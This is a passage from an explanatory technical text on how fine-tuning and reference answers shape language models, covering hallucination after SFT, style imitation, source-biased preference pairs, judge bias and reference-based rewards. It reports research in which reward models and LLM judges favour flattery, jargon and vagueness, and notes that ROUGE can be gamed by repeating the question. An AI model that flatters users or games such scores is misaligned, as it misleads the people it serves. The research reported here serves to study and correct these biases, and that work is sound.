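Training the model on unknown facts until it had memorized them made it fail nearly half of the questions it had previously answered reliably. The best training facts were the ones it already knew but sometimes got wrong. Imitation can apparently help a model use what it knows, in addition to changing its style.

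Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". In a data set with equal numbers of known and unknown facts, the resulting model answered 59 per cent of the questions and got 62 per cent of those right, while a model that answered every question got 43 per cent right. Correct answers therefore fell from 43 to 36 per cent of all questions, and wrong answers fell from 57 to 22 per cent. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a false answer harms the reader.

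This fits a result by Kang and others, which *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes. A fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions in the same way as the unfamiliar questions in its training data were answered. If those answers were confident, the model's will be too.

### Guessing or forgetting?

Gekhman and colleagues took their results on new relations as a sign that the model had learned to give answers without any basis in its knowledge. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on three newer models and reached a different explanation. In the case they report in most detail, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 93 per cent accuracy on known facts left out of training, then lost about 15 points as it learned 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy did not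 fall when the training data contained only known facts.

To find the cause, they taught the model invented places in real countries. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", which combines Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers. If the model were only learning to guess, both kinds should reduce its accuracy equally. With a million invented places, accuracy on real ones fell by 39 points for realistic names but by at most 4 for identifiers. With 10,000, it fell by 10.3 points for realistic names, 7.2 and 3.8 for two mixtures of names and random characters, and 2.1 for pure identifiers.

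Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory, in which each subject has an internal vector $k$ and each answer an output vector $u$. Teaching the model a new fact with the answer $a$ changes the score of an answer $y$ for an old subject by

$$\Delta s_y = \eta \, \langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u} \rangle \, \langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}} \rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the training step, $\bar{u}$ is the average output vector under the model's current predictions, and the angle brackets measure overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes Greece a slightly more likely answer for Milan, because the two names have similar vectors. A random identifier has much less overlap with Milan, so it does less damage.

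This is good evidence that new facts can overwrite old ones. It is weaker evidence about guessing, because Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model used to get right, and do not measure whether the model became more willing to make up answers about subjects it never knew. A habit of guessing might also apply only to questions that look like those in the training data, in which case learning about "Loc_fcfb46ee" would not make the model guess about Milan.

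If forgetting is the problem, some remedies keep the references. One remedy penalizes the KL divergence between the model's predictions and those of a copy saved after one epoch of training on known facts. This reduced the accuracy loss from 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as without the penalty. Updating only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, also protected old facts, but the model learned almost no new ones.

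Both remedies also worked on 15,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca data set. Factual accuracy, still tested with short questions, fell 7.4 points from its peak with standard SFT and 1.7 points with the penalty. An LLM judge rated the general answers about equally, with preference rates of 50.5 and 52.3 per cent.

### Biographies with more facts and more errors

In long answers, an unfamiliar reference can also train the model to write beyond what it has learned. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model write biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with retrieved documents. They trained the same model on these biographies and tested it on 183 other people, without documents. An automatic checker counted true and false claims.

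| Model | Correct claims (%) | True claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Original, with documents | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on biographies from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies with documents | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, its own more accurate biographies preferred | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, biographies with documents preferred | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

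Better references made the model worse, slightly with SFT (about two points) and more markedly with DPO. The preferred biographies used for DPO had more true claims and fewer false ones, yet the trained model wrote about 48 claims per biography instead of 36, and the increase consisted entirely of false claims. The model apparently learned to write as much detail as the preferred biographies contained, but without access to the documents that supplied it.

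The same thing happened with human references. Lin and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 3,200 requests with answers written by people. The original model, given five example biographies, averaged 15.3 true claims and 13.5 false ones. The trained model averaged 21.1 true claims and 26.8 false ones, so only about 30 per cent of the additional claims were true. A reader who wants a full biography may prefer the longer one, especially if they don't check it.

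### Learning an author's style

The strongest evidence for imitation comes from literary prose. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in passages of up to 450 words. The writers received 20 excerpts from the author they were imitating, a description of the style and a detailed outline of the content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

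They also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe the content of each, and trained the model to turn the descriptions back into the author's text. The training data did not include the passages that the writers and models had to recreate.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which, and nobody judged their own work. The paper reports odds ratios, such as 8.16 for the experts' judgments of style after fine-tuning. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the ordinary odds. A ratio of 8.16 therefore corresponds to choosing the AI passage 74 per cent of the time, since $(0.74/0.26)^2 \approx 8.1$, and not to a preference of eight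 to one. The table converts all the ratios in this way.

| AI passage preferred (%) | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, closeness to the author's style | 29 | 74 |
| Experts, quality of writing | 27 | 58 |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51 | 80 |
| General readers, quality of writing | 57 | 70 |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference on both questions. On quality, they modestly preferred the AI passages, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 52 to 63 per cent. General readers liked the AI passages more but agreed with each other much less. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes the same reversal in a similar experiment. In interviews afterwards, many of the writers said the value of writing lies in the process and the intention behind it.

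The fine-tuned models' passages shared little wording with the original books, so the models were not simply reciting them. They also lost some habits of AI prose, particularly its clichés. An AI detector flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages as AI-written, but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. The amount of training text made no clear difference, and fine-tuned passages won most comparisons on quality for 28 of the 30 authors.

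The token-level loss suits learning habits of style. A habit such as short sentences or sparse dialogue appears on nearly every page, so thousands of updates push the model in the same direction, whereas a fact such as the year a hall opened may appear only once. The model is also already able to write shorter sentences.

The comparison between prompting and fine-tuning is imperfect because prompting covers three models and 50 authors, while fine-tuning covers one model and 30 authors, with only one passage per author. Writing a 450-word passage from given content doesn't require planning a plot or keeping track of characters. The model that Zierstek and colleagues trained on whole novels drifted from its plan as the book went on, so a good passage doesn't guarantee a good novel. Nobody knows whether readers would have the same preferences if they knew that a model wrote the text.

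The study also doesn't show that the models wrote better than their references, because readers compared the quality of the AI passages with that of imitations by other writers, not with that of Atwood's own prose.

### When imitation raises preference

In these experiments, imitation produced text that readers liked better when the references were better than the model's own answers and the model could reproduce what made them better. Literary prose met both conditions. The biographies written with access to documents were more accurate than the model's own, but the model could copy only their level of detail.

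Both conditions depend on the model as well as the references. When Zhang and colleagues put five CNN/DailyMail references in the prompt of the original GPT-3, its coherence rating rose from 2.65 to 3.95 and the share of faithful summaries from 76 to 99 per cent. The same kind of references barely changed Instruct Davinci's results, because its summaries were already better. The same should apply when references are used for SFT instead of as prompt examples, so references that improve a weak model can limit a stronger one.

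A developer can therefore choose the source of the references separately for each request. Lin and colleagues kept the human answers for requests such as stories and used the model's own answers for factual questions. The resulting model made 19.5 false claims per biography, down from 26.8 with SFT on human answers alone, while true claims fell from 21.1 to 19.9. On general requests, an LLM judge still preferred the new model's answers slightly more than half the time. Accuracy improved less on another set of factual questions and did not improve on a third. Amatya and colleagues retested the full FLAME method, which adds DPO, on a newer model and also found no significant gain.

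Choosing better references does not fully remove the limit they place on a model. SFT on the best of three translations hardly improved ALMA, but training that also used the worst one did improve it. The best WebGPT system outperformed its human demonstrators only after a reward model had chosen from 64 of its answers. A model can do better than its references by leaving out their occasional mistakes, as Pegasus did, but SFT gives it no signal when it finds a better way to write the whole answer.

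## How imitation data biases judgments of preference

A reference answer can also serve as the winner of a preference pair, with the model's own answer to the same prompt as the loser. Developers can build preference pairs this way without asking anyone to compare the answers, but some of the labels will be wrong. Judging by both rating models' scores in the ALMA experiment, most such labels would have been wrong for translations into English.

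### Pairs that the reference always wins

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, train a model entirely on such pairs. Their method, SPIN, starts from a model that has already gone through SFT. In each round, the current model answers prompts from the SFT data, and training then compares each reference $y$ with the model's answer $y'$:

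$$L_{\text{SPIN}} = -\log \sigma\left(\lambda \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{p(y' \mid x)}{p_t(y' \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $p_t$ is the model at the start of the round. This is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$, the reference answer as the preferred response, and a starting model that changes every round.

Chen and colleagues derive the loss from a score that is high on references and low on the model's answers. *Inverse reinforcement learning* methods, which learn a reward from demonstrations, fit the same kind of score, as do contrastive losses that rank a reference above several model answers. All of these methods label text according to who wrote it.

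To see why this is risky, suppose that two things affect the score of a response: its quality $q$, and marks of its source $s$, such as stock phrases or formatting. Let $s$ be 1 for references and 0 for the model's answers. The predicted probability that the reference wins is

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(w_q \Delta q + w_s \Delta s)$$

where $\Delta$ means the reference's value minus the model's. Since $\Delta s = 1$ in every pair, the loss is

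$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{-(w_q \Delta q + w_s)}\right)$$

With $w_q = 0$, the loss is 0.007 at $w_s = 5$ and 0.00005 at $w_s = 10$. Raising $w_s$ alone drives the loss toward zero, so the score doesn't have to depend on quality. More pairs of the same kind don't help, because $\Delta s$ is 1 in those too.

Training does change the quality weight at first. The gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_s} = -(1 - P), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_q} = -(1 - P)\,\Delta q$$

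If the references are better by 0.2 in every pair, $w_q$ grows a fifth as fast as $w_s$. By the time $w_s$ reaches 5, $w_q$ is only 1 and $P$ is above 0.99, so learning has nearly stopped. If the references are worse on average, the first updates make $w_q$ negative and the score starts to penalize quality. Pairs of answers from the same model avoid the problem because their $\Delta s$ is 0, which means a larger $w_s$ can't lower the loss.

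In SPIN, the policy represents the score, so raising $w_s$ makes the marks of the references more probable in the policy's answers. Chen and colleagues give an example about how commuters travel in Southampton. The original model invented exact percentages, while the reference began by saying that it had no access to current data. After one round, the model opened with nearly the same disclaimer and gave no percentages. Training on this pair rewards both changes, although leaving out invented figures improves the answer and adding the disclaimer only makes it more like the reference.

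### Do the two sources become indistinguishable?

Chen and colleagues argue that the model's answers improve until nothing separates them from the references. Once the policy has picked up the marks, its answers in the next round carry them too, and $\Delta s$ shrinks. Under ideal conditions, each round changes the model as follows:

$$p_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto p_t(y \mid x) \left(\frac{p_{\text{authors}}(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

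Suppose 80 per cent of references contain a list but only 20 per cent of the model's answers do. With $\lambda = 2$, the model's share rises to 50, 67 and 74 per cent over three rounds. Once the model's answers have the same distribution as the references, either text in a pair is equally likely to be the reference. The best prediction is then 50 per cent for each, which gives a loss of 0.69, and preferring the references' source no longer helps. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a suitable $\lambda$, training stops only at this point, provided that some available model matches the distribution of references exactly.

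The argument is sound under those conditions, but SFT has the same target, so the ideal SPIN model also copies the references' mistakes. The preference for the source disappears without being replaced by a judgment of quality. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of references caps the model's performance.

The SPIN experiment used 50,000 prompts to train a 7-billion-parameter model. The model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds. The first round added 2.7 points, the second 1.3, and the last two about 1.0 together. Further epochs of SFT on the full data set added less than 1 point, so comparing the references with the model's own answers helped. From the second round on, SPIN also beat a version trained with DPO on 62,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4.

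The shrinking gains fit the claim that the two sources converge, but they would also shrink if the policy had stopped improving while its answers were still easy to tell from the references. A more direct test would train a separate classifier to distinguish the final model's answers from held-out references. The benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice questions and school mathematics, so they don't show what happens to long answers. Although Chen and colleagues describe the references as human data, OpenAI's models wrote the dialogues in the set they used, so SPIN probably teaches some features of another model's writing.

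### Pairs from two fixed models

Always taking the preferred answer from the same source can bias preference pairs even when both answers come from models. *Delta learning* makes pairs without a judge by having a larger and a smaller model answer every prompt and always preferring the larger model's answer. The larger model may well write better answers, but $\Delta s$ is again 1 in every pair.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how well a single feature, such as a bulleted list, predicts the winner. If the larger model uses it with probability $p_c$ and the smaller one with probability $p_r$, the accuracy is

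$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left|p_c - p_r\right|$$

For example, if the larger model uses lists in 80 per cent of its answers and the smaller model in 30 per cent, a rule that looks only for lists correctly guesses which model wrote an answer 75 per cent of the time. The average over all prompts can hide a stronger bias. Suppose the larger model puts a box around 90 per cent of its mathematical answers and 10 per cent of its others, while the smaller model does the reverse. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, the overall gap is zero, but a rule that takes the subject into account is right 90 per cent of the time.

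With a pool of generators, the gap varies from pair to pair. It averages to zero if the feature is unrelated to quality, but not if, for example, stronger models tend to write more lists.

To test this, Curci and colleagues took an existing preference data set, in which an LLM judge had ranked answers from several models, and regenerated the answers with single pairs of models. OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model the data set was designed for, gained 4.8 points on average with the original answers and lost 0.1 with single pairs. The single pairs lack both the variety of generators and the judge, so Curci and colleagues also mixed generators without a judge. The table shows the average change on seven benchmarks in percentage points.

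| Trained model | Many generators, with judge | Single pairs, average of five | Mixed pairs, nearly the same generators | Mixed pairs, nine generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 |

The nine-generator mixture recovers between a sixth and two-fifths of the gap for the first three models and nothing for Mistral. It also uses different generators and ranks them by benchmark scores instead of size, so the mixture of nearly the same generators is a better test of variety. That mixture beats the average single pair by less than half a point. Variety seems to help a little, but most of the original data set's advantage probably comes from the judge or the particular answers in it.

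There is better evidence that training can find a shortcut. DPO ranked winners above losers about 27 per cent more accurately with single pairs than with the original data, but the resulting models scored lower. If the pairs were easier to rank because the difference in quality was larger and more consistent, that difference should also have helped on the benchmarks. On school mathematics problems, a simple classifier that saw only formatting features separated two models' answers. It scored 83 per cent for one pair of models whose answers were about equally long and 100 per cent for another pair, on a scale where 50 per cent is chance and 100 per cent is perfect separation.

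Curci and colleagues did not remove these features and retrain, so the evidence linking formatting to the poor benchmark results is indirect. The benchmarks cover reasoning, code and following instructions. Essays probably contain at least as many stylistic clues, but the experiment does not measure how much those clues matter in essays.

### From training pairs to flattery and jargon

Preference data can favour a style even if no single source of answers always wins, because the better answers may happen to share that style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looks for this in the training data of four reward models, using five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness.

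In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response had a list, that response won 65.5 per cent of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4 per cent. Bharadwaj and colleagues then had a language model rewrite answers to increase one feature while keeping everything else roughly the same, and asked three people to compare each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the five features had a correlation of +0.36 with the reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

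The reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4 per cent of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness or jargon. Similarly, LLM judges preferred the flattering answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

People mostly shared the preference for lists, however. It had the larger of these two imbalances in the training data but the lowest disagreement with people, at 12.6 per cent. An imbalance in the data therefore isn't necessarily a bias, since readers may find lists useful.

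A small imbalance can still produce a nearly uniform preference when two answers are otherwise equal. If jargon were the only feature that mattered, a selection rate of 54.4 per cent would give it a weight of $\log(54.4/45.6) = 0.18$. With $\Delta q = 0$, the answer with more jargon would then score higher in every pair, though only slightly. The disagreement rates show which answer scores higher, but not how large a difference in quality would offset the effect of jargon. In reinforcement learning, even a small bonus can matter if the policy can add jargon without losing reward elsewhere.

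To correct the preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, added it to the losing answer and trained on the result. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for flattery. The same mechanism is working in reverse here, because $\Delta s$ is −1 in every added pair, so training pushes $w_s$ down even if people like the feature.

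### When a judge scores its own student

A judge can also favour a model that learned from the judge's own answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts. They used each set of answers to fine-tune a separate copy of a pretrained student model that had not yet learned from another assistant. The three large models then judged the students against each other on two tests of general requests.

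Write $W_{ab}$ for the win rate that judge $b$ gives to the student of $a$. For two models $a$ and $b$, the bias score simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{aa} - W_{ab}}{W_{aa} + W_{ab}} + \frac{W_{bb} - W_{ba}}{W_{bb} + W_{ba}}\right)$$

If each judge prefers its own student 60 per cent of the time, the score is 20 per cent. It is zero if the judges agree on the win rates, even if one student always wins.

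For the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, the score averaged 23.6 per cent with a 7-billion-parameter student and 27.9 per cent with a 14-billion-parameter one. The averages were 16.4 and 21.9 per cent for Llama and Gemini, but only −0.1 and 1.7 per cent for GPT-4o and Llama. All the large scores involve Gemini, so the effect may depend on how different two models' styles are. Li and colleagues also report larger scores for the smallest students they tested, and larger scores for subjective requests such as writing than for mathematics.

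They then varied the relation between the judge and the training data, using the 7-billion-parameter student and the comparison of GPT-4o with Gemini.

| Relation between judge and author of the training answers | Bias score (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| Author had learned from the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3 |
| Author had learned from the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3 |
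| Same family and series | 8.9 |
| Same family, different series | 2.8 |

The bias is almost as strong when an intermediate model separates the judge from the training answers, so a developer can't avoid it just by checking that the judge didn't write them. It is small between more distantly related models. OpenAI's models wrote SPIN's references, and GPT-4 normally scores MT-Bench, one of the tests on which SPIN improved. But the low bias score for models from different series suggests that this relation explains little of the gain.

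The score also depends on how the student learned. Li and colleagues measured 23.6 per cent after SFT on answers from GPT-4o or Gemini, but only 5.2 per cent when they first trained the student on human-written answers and then ran DPO on those models' preferences. With four of the models' answers in the prompt instead, the score was −2.7 per cent. Training on a related judge's answers apparently moves the student closer to that judge's preferences than training on the preferences themselves. Mixing in other training data lowered the score, but Li and colleagues found no safe threshold.

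The score doesn't show whether a judge recognizes its student or favours the same kind of writing. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, accuracy ranged from 30 to 53 per cent, roughly chance or worse. A small classifier trained on the answers identified which of the three students wrote them 82.4 per cent of the time. The answers therefore carry marks of their source, which may influence a judge even if it can't name the source.

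Li and colleagues tested this by having another language model rewrite the answers. Neutralizing style lowered the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent, and neutralizing formatting lowered it to 9.8. This supports the idea that surface features cause part of the bias. However, the rewriting model also added some of its own style to all the answers, which could make them harder to tell apart in other ways.

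### Human raters and imitation models in 2023

People can make the same mistake. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) examined the then-popular claim that small open models could nearly match ChatGPT by copying its answers. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, and rated around 70 per cent of the best model's answers as equal or better.

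On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, imitation made the models worse:

| Training | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. The models trained on broad conversations had mainly learned its style. When ChatGPT's answer contained a list, the original model's answer also contained one 13 per cent of the time. For the imitation model the figure was 81 per cent, about the same as for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 per cent. GPT-4's judgments showed the same trends as the crowd workers', so replacing human raters with a model would not have exposed the problem.

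The raters were partly right, because the imitation models stayed on task while the original models often failed to follow instructions. Short factual questions also test something different from the prompts the raters saw. But people without specialist knowledge can easily miss errors in a confident, well-organized answer. The models are old, and the result doesn't rule out teaching facts or skills by training on another model's answers. Even in this experiment, training on answers to similar questions closed much of the gap.

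### Separating quality from source

One remedy adds pairs that show the source to be irrelevant. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, use *ties*, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in features that should not matter. Each response counts as the winner half the time. With $\Delta q = 0$, the loss for a tie is

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\frac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(w_s) + \log \sigma(-w_s)\right]$$

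The loss on a tie is lowest when $w_s = 0$, so ties discourage any preference for the source. Suppose a data set has one tie for every pair that the reference wins. If we ignore quality, the best $w_s$ is 1.1 instead of infinity, and with nine ties per pair it is 0.2. Pairs that the reference always wins still increase $w_s$, but the model can no longer reach zero loss using the source alone.

Moya and colleagues tested ties on tasks where they controlled the irrelevant features. In one, a 1-billion-parameter model recommended hotels. Irrelevant details such as the building's age correlated with the better hotel in training and with the worse one in the test. With 500 random ties, the model chose correctly 74.6 per cent of the time. With the 500 ties in which an earlier DPO model most strongly preferred one response, it reached 92.1 per cent. In a similar test with emojis added to safe and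 unsafe answers, the figures were 59.3 and 68.4 per cent.

Ties between responses that differ only in emojis are easy to make, since software can delete the emojis. Ties between essays are much harder to make, because changing an essay's style may also make its argument clearer. Rewriting a reference answer in the model's own words while keeping its content, as Karan and colleagues did for SFT, could produce some ties for essays.

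Calibration is the most effective remedy measured for judges. Li and colleagues collected human-labelled pairs in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna. GPT-4 wrongly preferred the student's answer 17.8 points more often than it wrongly preferred the other. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate calibration set reduced this gap to 7.3 points. The gap was 15.6 when the judge was asked for step-by-step reasoning, 18.3 with an instruction in the prompt, and 18.7 when the answers were paraphrased. Rewriting had reduced the bias score in the earlier experiment, so removing surface features can make two judges agree more without bringing either closer to human judgments.

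To find out whether a scorer responds to quality or source, a developer can make them conflict. Take four versions of the description of the hall, with the right or wrong date, each in the style of the references or of the model. Suppose the right date adds 1 to quality, and use the weights from the SPIN example, $w_q = 1$ and $w_s = 5$. When both versions have the same style, the scorer gives the right date a 73 per cent chance of winning. If the right date is in the model's style and the wrong one in the references' style, the chance falls to

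$$\sigma(1 - 5) \approx 0.02$$

A test that always puts the right date in the references' style would not reveal this, because the correct answer would also be the one that resembles the references.

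## Reference answers as a standard for scoring whole responses

A reader who doesn't know when the hall opened can't tell whether 1932 or 1923 is right, but a reference answer can settle the question. The policy doesn't need to copy any of the reference. It writes its own response, and a scorer compares the two. The comparison is hard because the scorer should count agreement on the year but not on "big".

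### Counting shared words

The oldest scorers measure overlap. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $\ell$ words, the reference $m$ and the response $n$, the usual balanced score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\ell}{m + n}$$

If the reference is "The big hall opened in 1932", a word-overlap score gives the wrong response "The big hall opened in 1923" 0.83, because it shares five of the six words. The correct response "It has been open since 1932" scores 0.17 because it shares only the year. BERTScore compares vectors that a language model computes for the words, so it can give credit for "large" in place of "big". But like the features in energy-based fine-tuning, it may not distinguish 1932 from 1923.

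Overlap is even less informative for long answers, because any two texts on the same subject share many words. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, concluded that ROUGE-L is a poor guide to the quality of long answers and is easy to exploit, since an output that only repeats the question several times can get a respectable score.

In *LFQA-E*, a newer test, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) give every scorer a reference that experts have checked. They collected 1,618 questions from a Reddit forum and Chinese examinations, with 7,323 pairs of answers. They chose pairs that were hard to rank, such as student answers with similar marks. Annotators listed the key information in the reference and checked which answer contained more of it, and they could declare a tie. The table shows how often each scorer agreed with the annotators.

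| Scorer | English (%) | Chinese (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other human experts | 83.3 | 76.5 | 79.9 |
| Length alone | 42.8 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| ROUGE | 55.5 | 49.7 | 52.6 |
| BERTScore | 54.1 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 53.2 | 57.5 |
| o1-mini | 62.9 | 58.9 | 60.9 |

Annotators labeled how much information each answer shares with the reference, which should favor overlap metrics, but these metrics did only a little better than length alone. Counting shared words is therefore a poor measure of shared information, let alone of whether readers like the answer.

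The best automatic scorer, o1-mini, was 19 points behind the experts. Ties explain part of the gap. GPT-4o recognized only 9 per cent of the English ties and 15 per cent of the Chinese ones, and a metric that outputs a decimal number almost never produces a tie. The judges in the table are from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

### References with a style of their own

The wording of a reference may also influence people who score a text against it. In *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation* (2016), Fomicheva and Specia had people rate machine translations against a human translation, without the original text. They gave different raters different references for the same translations and found that the choice of reference strongly affected the ratings. Ma, Graham and others disputed this in 2017, arguing that the earlier analyses contained errors. They ran a new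 study with stricter quality control and found no significant evidence of the bias. It is therefore unclear how easily a reference influences careful raters.

*BLEU Might Be Guilty but References Are Not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) reports that standard reference translations have little variety and share a stiff style typical of translated text. Automatic metrics therefore give higher scores to systems that write in that style and lower scores to systems that write more naturally. When linguists paraphrased the references, the metrics agreed better with human judgments. This held for every modern metric examined, including ones that compare vectors, so replacing BLEU with a better metric would not have solved the problem by itself.

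Scoring without references can also be biased. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) point out in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* that a reference-free metric amounts to one model grading another. Such a metric favours text like its own model's and may penalize better text, including text written by people. LLM judges that favour answers from their own student models show a similar bias.

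Both kinds of scorer are biased, but their biases have different sources. Developers can replace, paraphrase or add references much more easily than they can change a judge model's preferences. The reference also supplies facts that the judge may lack. But a good answer may score lower for making a point that the reference left out.

### PrefBERT: learning to rate against a reference

A scorer can learn from ratings which differences from a reference matter. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, trained such a scorer, PrefBERT. It has only 150 million parameters and reads a reference and a response together. Its 19,000 training examples have ratings $s$ from 1 to 5, which become targets

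$$\frac{s - 1}{4}$$

so a rating of 4 becomes 0.75. Training minimizes the squared difference between the target and PrefBERT's output.

They then used PrefBERT as the reward to train an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained the same model with other rewards and with SFT on the references. GPT-4 rated the answers to all the test questions, and four of the paper's authors rated the answers to 150 of them without knowing which model wrote which.

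| Training | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Human ratings of 4 or 5 (%) | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.59 | 3.21 | 38 | 194 |
| SFT on the references | 2.59 | 1.93 | 13 | 146 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 3.37 | 3.31 | 42 | 182 |
| BERTScore reward | 3.49 | 3.23 | 41 | 180 |
| PrefBERT reward | 3.98 | 3.36 | 51 | 258 |
| Reward model without references | 3.99 | 2.55 | 32 | 710 |

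Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the references made the model much worse, while using the same references for scoring with PrefBERT made it slightly better. Many of the references came from Reddit, and others were written by an old OpenAI model or taken from web pages. The SFT model picked up their short, casual and sometimes evasive style. A reward only has to rank the policy's own responses, so a shallow reference can still help identify the response that answers the question. However, SFT ran for three epochs, compared with one for reinforcement learning, and used ten times the learning rate, so it probably changed the model more regardless of how the references were used.

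People rated the model trained with PrefBERT only 0.05 points higher on average than the one trained with ROUGE-L. This figure is doubtful, because Li and colleagues report an overall average of 3.36 for PrefBERT but averages of 3.5 to 3.6 on each of the three data sets, and the overall average can't be lower than all three. PrefBERT has a clearer lead in the share of high ratings. Part of that lead may come from presentation, since 81 per cent of its model's answers used structured formatting, up from 29 per cent before training, and annotators often found such answers easier to read.

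### How probable does the reference become?

Another way to compare a response with a reference is to measure how much probability the policy assigns to the reference after generating text. If that text captures what a good answer contains, the probability should rise. RLPR, which was first tested on answers of about ten words, uses the policy's token probabilities for the reference as the reward.

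Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *OPERA*, apply the idea to creative writing. For each prompt $x$, the model produces $N$ completions, each with some reasoning $u_i$ and an answer $y_i$. The software then calculates the log-probability of the reference $z$ after each completion:

$$\ell_i = \log p(z \mid x, u_i, y_i)$$

The reward is the share of the other completions that it beats:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j \ne i} \mathbf{1}[\ell_i > \ell_j]$$

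With 16 completions, a completion that ranks above 12 of the other 15 scores 0.8. Ranking removes the effect of difficult prompts, for which the reference is improbable whatever the model writes.

A second part of the reward counts the reasoning steps that contain a phrase such as "wait" or "let me think" and also make the reference more probable. For $k$ such steps, this part equals $\tanh(k/\tau)$. With $\tau = 2$, for example, one step gives 0.46, two give 0.76 and four give 0.96, so the model gains little from reconsidering over and over.

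These rewards apply to whole completions, but $\ell_i$ is the negative of the SFT loss on the reference. A response that makes "big" more probable can therefore receive as much reward as one that does the same for "1932". The advantage over SFT is that the policy is trained to write text that makes the reference more likely to follow, rather than to reproduce the reference.

An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 42.0 to 49.8 on one long-writing test, but by at most 1.6 points on three others. With the ranking reward alone, all four scores stayed within 0.7 points of the SFT model that training started from. When *OPERA* replaced its rewards with an LLM judge's scores on a list of criteria, results were lower on all four tests. The likelihood ranking correlated at 0.58 with rankings by strong LLM judges, so it partly reflects quality as those judges see it.

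### Checking keywords and style

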